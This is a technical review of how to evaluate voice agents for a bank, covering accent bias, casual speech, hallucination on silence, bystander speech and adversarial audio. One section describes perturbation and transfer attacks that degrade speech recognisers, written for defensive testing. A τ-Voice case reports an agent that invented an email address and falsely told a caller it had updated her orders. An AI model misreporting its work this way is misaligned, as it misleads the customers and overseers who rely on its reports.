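A voice system may give a caller with an accent a worse answer even when it transcribes every word correctly, so a transcription test can't detect the problem. In *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study from the EMNLP 2026 conference, models transcribed speakers accurately but scored some accents lower.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to compare the open-ended answers that audio models gave to speakers with six different accents. Answers to Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the comparisons and lost head-to-head against every other accent. But 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness were ties. Because the models were similarly polite even when they were less helpful, a caller would find the bias hard to notice. The gap in helpfulness between the best- and worst-treated accents varied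 by model, at 0.59 points on a five-point scale for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni.

*VIBE* (2026) measures how much a model's answers change with the speaker's accent across five tasks. On a collection with 24 non-native speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 for giving advice and 1.97, the lowest of the five, for reviewing a job candidate. The low hiring score is somewhat reassuring, but a small bias can matter a great deal if a company applies it to thousands of applicants. The ranking of models by accent bias was similar on a second collection with different accents and sentences (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is an identical ranking), so the result is unlikely to have come from a few unusual voices.

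*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), by contrast, found that the nine audio models it tested were relatively robust to demographic factors, but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. The type of question may explain the difference, because a slight loss of helpfulness can show up in a paragraph of advice but be too small to change the choice among fixed options.

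In a cascaded voice agent, the language model receives only a transcript. If the transcript is correct, it hides the caller's accent, though dialect words may still reveal where the caller comes from. A speech-to-speech system receives the caller's voice, so the accent could affect its answers. A bank considering such a system could have speakers with different accents ask for the same loan advice in identical words, then compare the advice as well as the transcripts. It would need several speakers for each accent, or it might measure the system's response to one person's voice rather than to the accent.

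## Testing on informal and spontaneous speech

A customer who can read "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna" from a card may say "Yeah, can you, um, send Anna fifteen quid?" on a real call. The two requests differ in register, the level of formality of speech, which ranges from read text to casual conversation. Developers can't tell from a single error rate on casual speech whether the filler, the slang or the speed caused the errors, so it helps to test each feature separately.

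### Features of informal speech

Each feature needs its own rule for what counts as a correct transcript. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for a collection of role-played service calls. The transcribers keep fillers, repetitions and false starts, and mark each abandoned word. They write dialect pronunciations in standard spelling but keep dialect words and grammar as spoken. Tay and colleagues built separate test sets for short replies, unfinished sentences and code-switching (changing language within a conversation or sentence). The table combines their methods with simple ones a bank could use.

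| Feature | Example | Where test items come from | Correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced pronunciation | "fifteen" with the "t" dropped | The same person says a sentence carefully, then casually | Standard spelling |
| Slang and dialect grammar | "fifteen quid" | Speakers make a request in their own words | The words as spoken |
| Disfluency | "um, fif- fifteen" | Unscripted recordings, labelled afterwards | Verbatim or cleaned up, as long as the tester states which |
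| Very short reply | "yeah" | Clips of under six words | The word itself |
| Unfinished sentence | "send fifteen pounds to" | Recordings cut off partway | Only what comes before the cut |
| Code-switching | "send fifteen pounds to mi abuela" | Recordings of mixed-language speech | Each word in its own language and script |

Neither collection scores reduced pronunciation or slang separately, so a bank would have to record its own test items for them. It should also check whether the system gets slang amounts right, because WER counts "pounds" for "quid" and "tenor" for "tenner" as one error each, although only the second loses the amount.

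Some unfinished sentences have no clearly correct transcript. Tay and colleagues cut some recordings in the middle of a word and use the shortened transcript as the reference. If the audio stops halfway through "fifteen", a recogniser that writes the whole word is marked wrong, although many people would also write the whole word. Cutting between words avoids this problem but makes the test easier.

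### Read speech and conversation

In tests by Tay and colleagues, the average English WER was 4.1% on read sentences and 19.9% on conversation, even without added distortion. The gap was about 15 percentage points in Japanese, 14 in Korean and 7 in Chinese.

Informality can't explain the whole gap, because the read and conversational recordings also differ in speakers, topics and recording conditions. The read sentences come from FLEURS, a public benchmark, and cover subjects such as Tibetan meditation, while the conversations come from MagicData datasets. Beck and colleagues add that tests of read speech can favour systems with strong language models, which may have seen the underlying text during training. Differences in transcription style can also widen the gap.

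*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) is better designed to isolate register. Each speaker reads a set passage on a video call, then has a relaxed conversation with a partner. The main differences between the two recordings are speaking style and word choice, because the speaker is the same and the microphone and room should be too. A tester could separate style from word choice by transcribing part of the conversation and asking the same person to read their own words aloud. Any gap in accuracy between the original speech and the reading would come mostly from pronunciation, speed and rhythm.

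### Short replies, cut-off sentences and mixed languages

Tay and colleagues took their short and cut-off clips from YODAS, a collection of YouTube speech, and their code-switched clips from the SwitchLingua dataset. The code-switched columns give the mixed error rate.

| Error rate | Short, English | Cut off, English | Chinese and English | Japanese and English | Korean and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
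| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% | 38.1% | 21.9% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 80.5% | 211.7% |
| Nova 2 | 43.2% | 13.5% | 33.7% | 32.0% | 56.4% |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 15.3% | 20.7% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best system in four of the five columns and the worst on short English replies. A bank that chose it because it handled callers who mix languages well could have trouble when those callers answered "yes" or "no".

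The scores on short replies need some care. The 318 English clips average only 1.2 seconds. If they average three words each, the whole test has fewer than 1,000 words, so a few long outputs can change the result substantially. When one speaker said "Yeah", the system returned a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio, giving a WER of 1,600% for that clip. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher WER on short replies than Gemini 2.5 Pro but a lower share of transcripts with hallucinations (27.3% against 35.4%), so its errors may have been less frequent but longer. Some errors may also be harmless spelling differences, such as between "hmm" and "mm".

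Short replies also cause errors in real use. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people compare voice models during their own conversations in more than 60 languages. GPT Realtime 1.5 often answered in the wrong language after misunderstanding a short, noisy prompt. One or two unclear words give a model little evidence of which language is being spoken.

### Why recognisers finish other people's sentences

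Many recognisers write a transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece from both the audio and the text so far. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

P(next word | audio, earlier words) ∝ P(next word | earlier words) × P(audio | next word, earlier words)

The first factor on the right reflects what the model has learned about language, and the second measures how well the audio fits. Stopping counts as one of the options for the next word. Modern recognisers usually learn the combined probability directly, but the formula is still useful for thinking about their mistakes.

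Suppose a call cuts out after "send the money to". In text made of complete sentences, another word almost always follows. If the model has learned to expect one 99% of the time, the audio must favour stopping by more than 99 to 1 before the model will stop. A long, clear silence could easily do that, but an abrupt cut or a burst of noise that might contain a word may not.

Once the model invents a word, it treats that word as part of the earlier text, which makes another invention more likely. This is probably how the four words "so Putin took the" grew into a full sentence about the West. In an example from Tay and colleagues, a user says "delete" and then the connection fails. If the recogniser writes "delete all", an agent may erase much more than the user asked for.

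Very short replies cause a similar problem because they contain little sound to outweigh the model's prior predictions. Tay and colleagues suggest two further causes: software that detects where speech starts and stops can easily cut off part of a short word, and many developers remove very short recordings from their training data.

### "Fifty, sorry, fifteen"

To act correctly on "Transfer fifty, sorry, fifteen pounds to Anna", an agent has to wait for the correction, recognise both numbers, and replace the first with the second.

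A tester can separate these three abilities by running the same request three ways. First, the tester gives the agent's language model a correct written transcript. If it chooses £50, it has misinterpreted the correction. Next, the tester gives the system the complete recording at once, and any new failures probably come from mishearing. Finally, the tester plays the recording live. Failures that appear only then are probably due to timing, especially if longer pauses before "sorry" make them more common. Ivry and colleagues point out that noise over the start of a correction can also make an unfinished request seem complete.

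The agent can sometimes start work early. For example, it can look up Anna's account while the caller is still speaking, because it can discard the result. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent can use early guesses for this kind of preparation without authorising anything irreversible, and that a test should check whether any outside action went through before the correction took effect. *RASSG* (2026) describes an earlier system that lets users change or cancel unfinished tool calls and holds back sensitive ones until the user confirms. For a bank, this is probably better than slowing down every reply.

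### Full-Duplex-Bench-v3

Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 (Lin et al.) contains 100 recordings from 12 people, including native English speakers and non-native speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. The speakers got a detailed scenario and made the request in their own way, mostly using built-in microphones. After each request, the researchers added 30 seconds of background sound from the speaker's surroundings, because sudden digital silence would sound unnatural.

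The agents called simulated services for travel, finance, housing and shopping. To pass, an agent had to choose exactly the expected tools and give every tool the right values. GPT-4o judged the values and allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%. This check would still catch an agent that entered £50 instead of £15, but a bank should require exact amounts.

The pass rates by type of disfluency were:

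| Pass@1 | Filler | Pause | Hesitation | False start | Self-correction | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% | 54% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| Cascade | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% | 45% |
| Grok | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% | 43% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% | 41% |

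Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections remain difficult for every system. The table supports this for the cascade, Gemini Live 3.1 and Grok, which did much worse on self-corrections than overall. But GPT-Realtime passed 59% of them, almost the same as its overall rate, and did slightly worse on pauses, so its failures on self-corrections may have had little to do with the corrections themselves.

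Some of these differences could also be due to the tasks. GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the finance tasks and 31% of the housing tasks, a far larger gap than any between types of disfluency. The benchmark has no fluent versions of the same requests. A bank could make that comparison by recording each caller twice, once with the correction and once without.

The samples are small as well. Lin and colleagues describe 21 self-correction scenarios, but all the published scores are multiples of 1/17, so they seem to be based on 17 recordings. GPT-Realtime would then have passed 10 and the cascade 3. If the two were equally good and the results independent, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time. But six systems make 15 pairs to compare, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

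One case shows how timing causes errors. A speaker asked for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changed the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because its recogniser had finalised the first part of the sentence before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime, of the six systems, both made the right calls and gave a correct spoken answer.

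Timing is only part of the difficulty. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 65% of the tasks on the same benchmark, compared with 61% for GPT-Realtime. Gemini takes a complete turn before it responds, so it can't act too early. It scored 97.0% for choosing tools but only 72.5% for the values it gave them, so most of its failures probably came from wrong values.

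Newer systems may do better. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. That figure isn't specific to self-corrections, so a bank would still need to test those separately.

### Audio MultiChallenge

A caller may also correct something from several minutes earlier. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight user turns each, from 47 speakers. In its 117 Voice Editing conversations, users change their minds within a sentence ("four yuccas, hmm no six") or revise an earlier request, then typically ask for a summary that includes every change.

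Every model gets the same conversation history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's turns as text, and the benchmark scores only the model's final reply. This makes the comparison fair, because an early mistake can't change the rest of the conversation for one model. It also means that the benchmark doesn't test when an agent acts. The model o4-mini judges whether each reply meets every requirement on a list. Its decisions agreed closely with those of human graders (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

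Voice Editing was the hardest part, with an average pass rate of 18%. Gemini 3 Pro did best at 49.6%. GPT Realtime passed 22.2% when it answered in text and 17.1% when it answered in speech. With only 117 conversations, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro (43.6%) could be due to chance.

These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often a model handles ordinary corrections correctly. Contributors were trying to make a model fail, and each conversation ended when GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The benchmark may also be somewhat harder for those two models than for others, because its cases were selected using their mistakes.

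Most of the difficulty seems to come from following the conversation rather than hearing it. Gosai and colleagues gave language models a Whisper transcript in place of the audio, after removing conversations that depended on background sounds or interruptions. GPT-5 passed 51.2% of the remaining tasks from the transcript, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 55.6% from the audio. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 49.9% with transcripts, so the audio still helped.

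Gosai and colleagues replaced the human recordings with synthetic speech made from Whisper transcripts. On Voice Editing, the pass rate of models answering in text rose from 30.2% to 33.7%. They think this is because the synthetic speech was slower and more structured, and transcription had lost some of the hesitations. The pass rate of models answering in speech fell slightly, from 14.9% to 12.9%, which is harder to explain.

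Scores on the whole benchmark have improved since the paper appeared. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.5% of the conversations with spoken answers, up from 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. It needed its highest reasoning setting to reach that score, and even at the next setting down it takes 2.33 seconds to start speaking, which many callers would notice.

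### Role-played and real calls

The collection by Beck and colleagues is the closest public match to a bank's telephone service. It has 129 hours of English speech from 156 speakers across 14 accents. Pairs of speakers played an agent and a customer in calls of about ten minutes on 16 subjects, including banking and insurance. They could agree on a general scenario beforehand but had no script. AppTek commissioned the recordings for testing and had not previously published any of them, so the recognisers first tested on them are unlikely to have been trained on them.

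Beck and colleagues tested 12 open recognisers and found an average WER of 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American, 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean. Most of these figures are well below the 19.9% that Tay and colleagues found for English conversation. The two studies used different systems, but the contrast is another reason not to treat "conversation" as a single level of difficulty.

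How the software divided up the calls could matter more than accent. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.7% when people marked where each stretch of speech began and ended, 15.0% when a program found the boundaries, and 42.9% when the audio was cut into 30-second blocks. Fixed blocks can split a sentence, and because each recording contains only one speaker, they can also include long silences while the other person talks. Split sentences and long silences both make invented text more likely. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER between 7.8% and 8.3% in all three conditions. A bank should therefore test a recogniser with the same segmentation software it will use on live calls.

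The reference transcripts are good but not perfect. A program picked out the 10% of segments that looked most doubtful, and transcribers found and corrected minor mistakes in about 40% of them. Beck and colleagues did not measure how often two transcribers would agree. This matters most for the easiest accents, where the best systems have error rates near 5% and some of the errors counted against them may be mistakes in the references.

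Role-played calls like these can be published because the speakers can consent and use invented names and account numbers. Role-play also puts each voice on its own channel and keeps recording conditions similar across accents. But the speakers have no money at stake, most recorded in quiet homes, and Beck and colleagues discouraged excessive profanity, so the collection probably has too few angry customers and too few calls from noisy places such as buses. Beck and colleagues also note that speakers may not know the technical terms of the business they are acting out. Role-play can be harder than real life in one respect, because someone inventing an account number may hesitate more than someone reading it from a card.

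Real calls avoid these problems but are difficult to share. Ashungafac and colleagues keep their set of real African call-centre recordings private, so other researchers can't check results on it. Few tests of whole agents use human speech at all. Negi and colleagues found it in only 5 of 21 benchmarks that measure task outcomes, and the speakers in one of those, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, were also acting out scenarios.

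A bank can measure how much its recogniser's accuracy differs between real and role-played calls. With its customers' consent, it could transcribe a few hundred real calls, replace the private details, and have volunteers act out the same situations over the same phone system. If the recogniser does much worse on the real calls, public role-play scores are probably too optimistic for the bank's service.

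## Adversarial audio, silence and bystander speech

Adding random café noise to a thousand calls tests the average case, which is how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. In a worst-case test, a program searches for the change that does the most damage within a set limit. A bank needs average-case tests to estimate how many callers will have trouble, and worst-case tests to judge what a fraudster could do. Even without an attacker, silence or a bystander's voice can make an agent act on words the caller never said.

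### Searching for the worst change

Speech Robust Bench includes a worst-case search. In general form, the program looks for a small added sound, δ, that does the following:

maximise L(M(x + δ), y), subject to SNR ≥ limit

Here x is the original recording, M(x + δ) is the recogniser's output for the altered recording, y is the correct transcript, and L measures how badly the output fits y. The program uses L instead of WER because WER changes in jumps, which makes it hard to search on directly.

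Without a limit, the program could drown out the speech. Shah and colleagues set limits between 10 and 40 dB. A listener may not notice the added sound at 40 dB but can easily hear it at 10 dB, so an average over the whole range is weak evidence about changes that people can't hear.

The search is also much more effective when testers can inspect the recogniser's internal workings, as Shah and colleagues could, than when they can only try sounds and read the transcripts. Testers don't have this access to a commercial service that keeps its model private, so they can't compare open and closed systems on equal terms.

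Some of the changes in the benchmark are specific to one utterance, so an attacker would need the recording in advance. Others add a single sound, computed from one set of recordings, to different recordings. Shah and colleagues consider the reusable sound more realistic. It is probably the greater concern for live calls to a bank, because a fraudster can't know exactly how a caller will say "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna."

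The table gives results for five of the English recognisers, all from 2024 or earlier. The first column is the normalised score for ordinary difficulties, so its values can't be compared with those in the other two, which give WER degradation in percentage points. Lower is better in every column.

| Recogniser | Ordinary difficulties | Change made for one utterance | Reusable change |
|---|---|---|---|
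| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Of the five models, Whisper large-v2 coped best with ordinary difficulties and wav2vec 2.0 large coped worst. Under adversarial attack, wav2vec 2.0 large was the most resistant to changes made for a single utterance but the least resistant to changes that can be reused across utterances. It still had the best average over the two kinds of attack in the benchmark's main English comparison, so that average would mislead a bank worried mainly about reusable sounds.

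Shah and colleagues found that models trained with CTC, including wav2vec 2.0, generally resisted attacks best. These models label each slice of audio without relying on the words already transcribed, so one error may be less likely to cause others. But a CTC version of Parakeet lost 71.2 points to changes tailored to a single utterance, slightly more than the version in the table, so the training method can't fully explain the resistance.

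*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) updates these results with tests of four public recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The limit was 27 dB, at which the added sound has about a five-hundredth of the speech's power. An attack with full access to the models raised every WER above 100%. A wav2vec 2.0 model still had the lowest WER in each language, at 102% to 125%, but its transcripts were also useless.

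The earlier search was probably weaker, since it raised wav2vec 2.0's WER by only 31 points on average, although the languages and model versions also differ. Any worst-case test can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but when a test finds little damage, the search may simply have been poor.

Many companies adapt a public recogniser using their own recordings and keep the adapted model private. Nafez and colleagues found that this secrecy gives little protection against adversarial audio. Changes to the audio designed using only the public models raised the adapted models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, without querying the adapted models. A defensive training method reduced the WER under attack to 27.8% but raised the WER on clean speech to 18.9%, so ordinary callers would get slightly worse transcripts.

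The defence was less effective against an attacker who knew how it worked. For three of the recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, average WER rose from about 24% under the original attack to about 43% under the informed one. A bank buying a "hardened" recogniser should ask which kind of attacker the vendor assumed.

### What a worst-case test must report

A report of a worst-case test should state how much access the tester had and exactly how the recogniser was configured. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) found that attacks were less effective when the recogniser used a different numerical precision, and so rounded its calculations differently. A test on a slightly different set-up could therefore make the deployed system look safer than it is.

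The limit should be stated as a number and, ideally, backed by a listening test, because two sounds at the same SNR can sound very different. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A bank could reduce this risk by limiting how often a caller can retry a payment.

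Testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack, because some attacks aim to cause any errors and others aim for a particular false transcript. A targeted change from "fifteen" to "fifty" is more dangerous for a bank than random errors. The definition also affects which scores are good. In the precision study, a WER near zero meant the attack had succeeded, apparently because WER was measured against the attacker's chosen text.

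Finally, the report should state whether the recogniser received the audio directly as a file or through a microphone that picked it up from a loudspeaker. Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones alter a carefully designed sound and may weaken its effect. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played both clean and altered speech aloud in one indoor set-up. The WER was 7.45% for the clean speech and 78.23% for the altered speech. The clean playback is an important control because it shows that the loudspeaker and room alone caused few errors.

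A single test set-up can't represent every call. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of systems that identify people by voice, used three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300 and three recording devices. The researchers worked in a soundproof studio, which helped isolate the effect of the equipment but left out the effect of ordinary rooms. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) recommends testing in rooms with reverberation times from about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

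Testers should also check that a system that refuses a harmful request in clean audio still refuses it when the audio is altered.

### Silence and sounds without speech

A silence test uses recordings with no speech at all to check whether the recogniser invents words. If a bank's voice agent asks "Shall I send it?" and the caller says nothing, but the recogniser outputs "okay", the agent may send the money. Inserted noise gaps test for invented words in the middle of speech.

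Testers can't calculate an ordinary WER for these recordings, because the reference has no words to divide by. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) instead uses the share of clips for which the recogniser writes anything:

non-speech hallucination rate = clips with any text / all clips

Running the system on audio that contains no speech is one of the cheapest tests a bank can do. Any text the system produces is wrong, so the bank needs no transcribers and no language model to judge whether an error is a hallucination.

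*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of silence, artificial noise and everyday sounds. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. "Okay" made up 0.94% of the outputs, which is about four in every thousand files tested. That rate would be a concern for an agent that treats "okay" as permission to move money.

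Other tests of the same model found much higher rates:

| Test of Whisper large-v3 | Clips with text |
|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues, mixed sounds | 40.3% |
| *AURA*, city sounds, after normalisation | 89.2% |
| *AURA*, city sounds, before normalisation | 98.0% |
| *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 4,421 real clips | 100% |

In *AURA* (2026), normalisation alone changed the rate by almost nine points, presumably because some outputs contained only punctuation or symbols. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) used clips of real audio in which a speech detector had found no speech. A retrained version of Whisper produced words for only 8.5% of these clips, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

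Clip length may explain some of the remaining differences. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips. A test that uses only ten-second clips would greatly understate how often the model produces text for one-second and thirty-second clips. A bank should test with the lengths of silence that occur in its own calls.

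Silence around speech can also cause errors. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added silence before the speech, after it or both. They detected hallucinations in 17.1% of the new transcripts, compared with 21.1% when they added other sounds. The original transcripts were correct, so the added audio is the likely cause of the hallucinations.

Using a speech detector to remove the parts without speech before transcription cut Whisper's WER on speech with added sounds from 104.8% to 8.0% with SileroVAD, but only to 68.3% with a less effective detector. Deleting repeated text and known false phrases also helped, but a bank can't safely delete every "thank you", since callers really say it. As with segmentation software, testers should use the live system's own detector.

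*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that four recent recognisers hallucinated on only 0.01% to 0.4% of speech clips. These rates don't measure what the recognisers output when nobody speaks, which requires a separate silence test.

A silence test isn't enough on its own, because a recogniser that never wrote anything would get a perfect score. *AURA* reports a less extreme case, in which one training method reduced Whisper's hallucination rate on city sounds from 89.2% to 0.97% but raised its WER on clean audiobook speech from 1.9% to 15.2%. A gentler method gave a hallucination rate of 4.4% and a WER of 2.1%, which is much better for most uses.

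#### The silence tests in AfriSpeech-MultiBench

Ashungafac and colleagues included recordings with no speech, clips under 3.5 seconds and speech with deliberate pauses. To score the recordings with no speech, they replaced every empty transcript, whether reference or output, with the same made-up word. If the recogniser correctly writes nothing, its output matches the reference. If it writes five words, it makes five errors against a one-word reference, which is a word error rate of 500%.

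The resulting "WER" is the average number of invented words per clip, multiplied by 100. Whisper large-v3's score of 41.9% therefore means about 0.42 invented words per clip. That could come from one invented word in each of 42% of clips or ten in each of about 4%, and the second pattern would be much easier for software to detect.

| Recogniser | No speech | Speech with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Intron Sahara V2 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
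| Google Chirp V3 | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 73.1% | 15.1% |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 211.6% | 23.9% |

Parakeet TDT invented more words than Whisper on audio without speech but did better on speech with pauses, so neither test can replace the other. The pause results include ordinary recognition errors, and there are no scores for the same speech without pauses, so we can't tell how much the pauses reduced accuracy.

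Sahara V2's perfect score needs independent confirmation, because its developer ran the benchmark and tested each system only once. Sahara's published WER on speech with pauses is 7.59% in the results table but 11.23% in the text. GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 2.0 Flash also have identical scores on two of the three tests, which may be a copying error.

#### Leading questions

The wording of a question can encourage an audio model to invent speech. When *HalluAudio* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what the speaker said in audio without intelligible speech, the model answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." But in *MECAT* (2025), the same model correctly reported no speech in two silent clips. Both the clips and the instructions differed, so this isn't a matched comparison, but testers should try a neutral question alongside one that assumes someone is speaking.

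Newer models also give answers that the audio doesn't support, even when the recording isn't silent. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) asked ten models open-ended questions about speech, music and other sounds. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash gave unsupported answers 36.5% of the time, although all ten models did better on speech than on music or other sounds.

Testers can also replace a single important word with silence. Ivry and colleagues propose removing the number from a spoken delivery address and checking whether the agent asks for it. They count a guess as a failure even if it is right. A bank could do the same with an amount such as "fifteen", since an agent that guesses it correctly once may guess wrongly the next time.

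### Taking a bystander's words for the caller's

A bystander test needs recordings in which the same words call for different actions depending on who says them. For the bank, a small set might look like this:

| After the caller says "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna" | Correct action |
|---|---|
| Nobody speaks | Prepare a £15 transfer |
| The caller says "No, fifty" | Change the amount to £50 |
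| A friend says "No, fifty" | Ask the caller which amount is right |
| A friend talks about dinner | Prepare a £15 transfer |

Lee and colleagues built a larger test from about 2,000 synthetic interruptions. Under their rules, an assistant should take a bystander's remark into account if it helps with the user's request, and otherwise ignore it. Five existing models followed these rules in only 19% to 24% of cases. Poor speech recognition was probably not the main cause, because the researchers kept only recordings that Whisper transcribed without error.

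Telling the model Qwen2.5-Omni that several people were in the room, and whether to use or ignore the second speaker, raised its score from 24% to 37%. But Lee and colleagues found that the model had mostly begun to ignore the second part of the recording, whatever it contained, and its answers became slightly less helpful.

The researchers then trained the model on interruptions. They also tested it on about 2,000 recordings in which one voice spoke words that sounded like an interruption.

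| Qwen2.5-Omni | Followed the rules for interruptions | Treated one voice as two people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 12% |
| Trained on interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| Also trained on ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| Also trained on the same words in one voice | 83% | 16% |

The three trained versions look equally good if the test contains only interruptions. The first two had mainly learned which words are common in interruptions, so they often attributed a caller's own "No, fifty" to someone else. The original model's 12% doesn't indicate skill either, because it rarely detected a second speaker.

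On 100 real recordings from meetings, a television comedy and the researchers' own sessions, training raised the score from 17% to 60%, still well below the 83% on synthetic speech. Both scores depend on the researchers' rules, and a bank may want stricter ones for payments.

*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines 500 genuine requests with 582 clips of speech not meant for the assistant, recorded by people wearing smart glasses. An assistant would score 54% by ignoring everything and 46% by ignoring nothing. Kimi-Audio scored 47.0%, less than it would have scored by ignoring everything, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.4% with extra reasoning. Testers should report missed requests and wrongly accepted speech separately, because a single accuracy figure does not show which error a system makes.

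Using several microphones raised the accuracy of the researchers' own model from 85.4% to 93.9%, probably because the direction of a voice helps identify the speaker. An ordinary phone call usually reaches the bank as a single audio channel, so a test on multi-microphone recordings would overstate accuracy on such calls.

Testers who mix voices artificially should report how loud the bystander is and how much the two voices overlap. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025) made the bystander 10 to 25 dB quieter than the wearer and varied the overlap from none to complete. That range suits a bystander across a room, but a friend leaning towards the caller's phone could be almost as loud as the caller, so a bank should test that case too.

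## Testing whole voice agents on tasks

To send £15 to Anna through a voice agent, a caller has to pass a security check, name the payee, give the amount and confirm it. The agent may recover from an error at one of these steps or fail because of it, so testers have to run the whole call and check the account afterwards.

Running hundreds of calls with real people is slow and expensive, so testers usually simulate the caller. Negi and colleagues found that 10 of the 13 evaluations checking an agent's actions or their results used a simulated caller or environment.

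### A simulated call, step by step

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that turns customer-service tasks from an older text benchmark into phone calls. The paper gives a detailed record of one such call, to an online shop.

The testers start by setting a goal for the caller, Mei Patel, who wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one and correct her address. She knows her name and address but not her email. The testers also specify what the database should contain at the end, which differs from its starting contents in four places: the jigsaw in one order, the delivery address on two orders, and the address on her account.

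During the call, the language model GPT-4.1 writes Mei's side of the conversation one utterance at a time. Its instructions are to be brief, include some hesitations, spell out names and never invent information. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, the model also decides whether Mei should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

A speech synthesiser then reads the text aloud. Software adds street noise at an SNR of about 15 dB and louder sounds such as car horns, muffles some utterances, drops short pieces of audio, and passes the result through the G.711 landline codec. The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of a fifth of a second, so both can talk at once. The simulation can run slower than real time, so the testers can use a slower, more capable model for the caller.

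These are some of the main events in the call:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:08 | The agent starts talking over Mei's opening request |
| 0:22 | The agent searches for an email address it has invented and finds no account |
| 1:00 | The agent finds the account using her name and postcode |
| 1:22 | Mei says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent replies to it |
| 2:08 | Mei accepts a 500-piece puzzle, and the agent says nothing for five seconds |
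| 2:15 | Mei gives up waiting and asks about her address |

The agent eventually corrected the address on the account. It falsely told Mei that it had also corrected the orders, and it never exchanged the puzzle. The final database contained only one of the four required changes, so the call failed. A tester who read only the agent's replies could easily have thought the address problem was solved. A more persistent caller might have got the puzzle exchanged, since Mei changed the subject when the agent fell silent.

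### Clean and realistic calls in τ-Voice

Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech systems on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They used two kinds of call, realistic and clean. The realistic calls had noise, varied accents, interruptions and other distractions. The clean calls had none of these but still went through the landline codec.

| Tasks completed | Clean | Realistic |
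|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |

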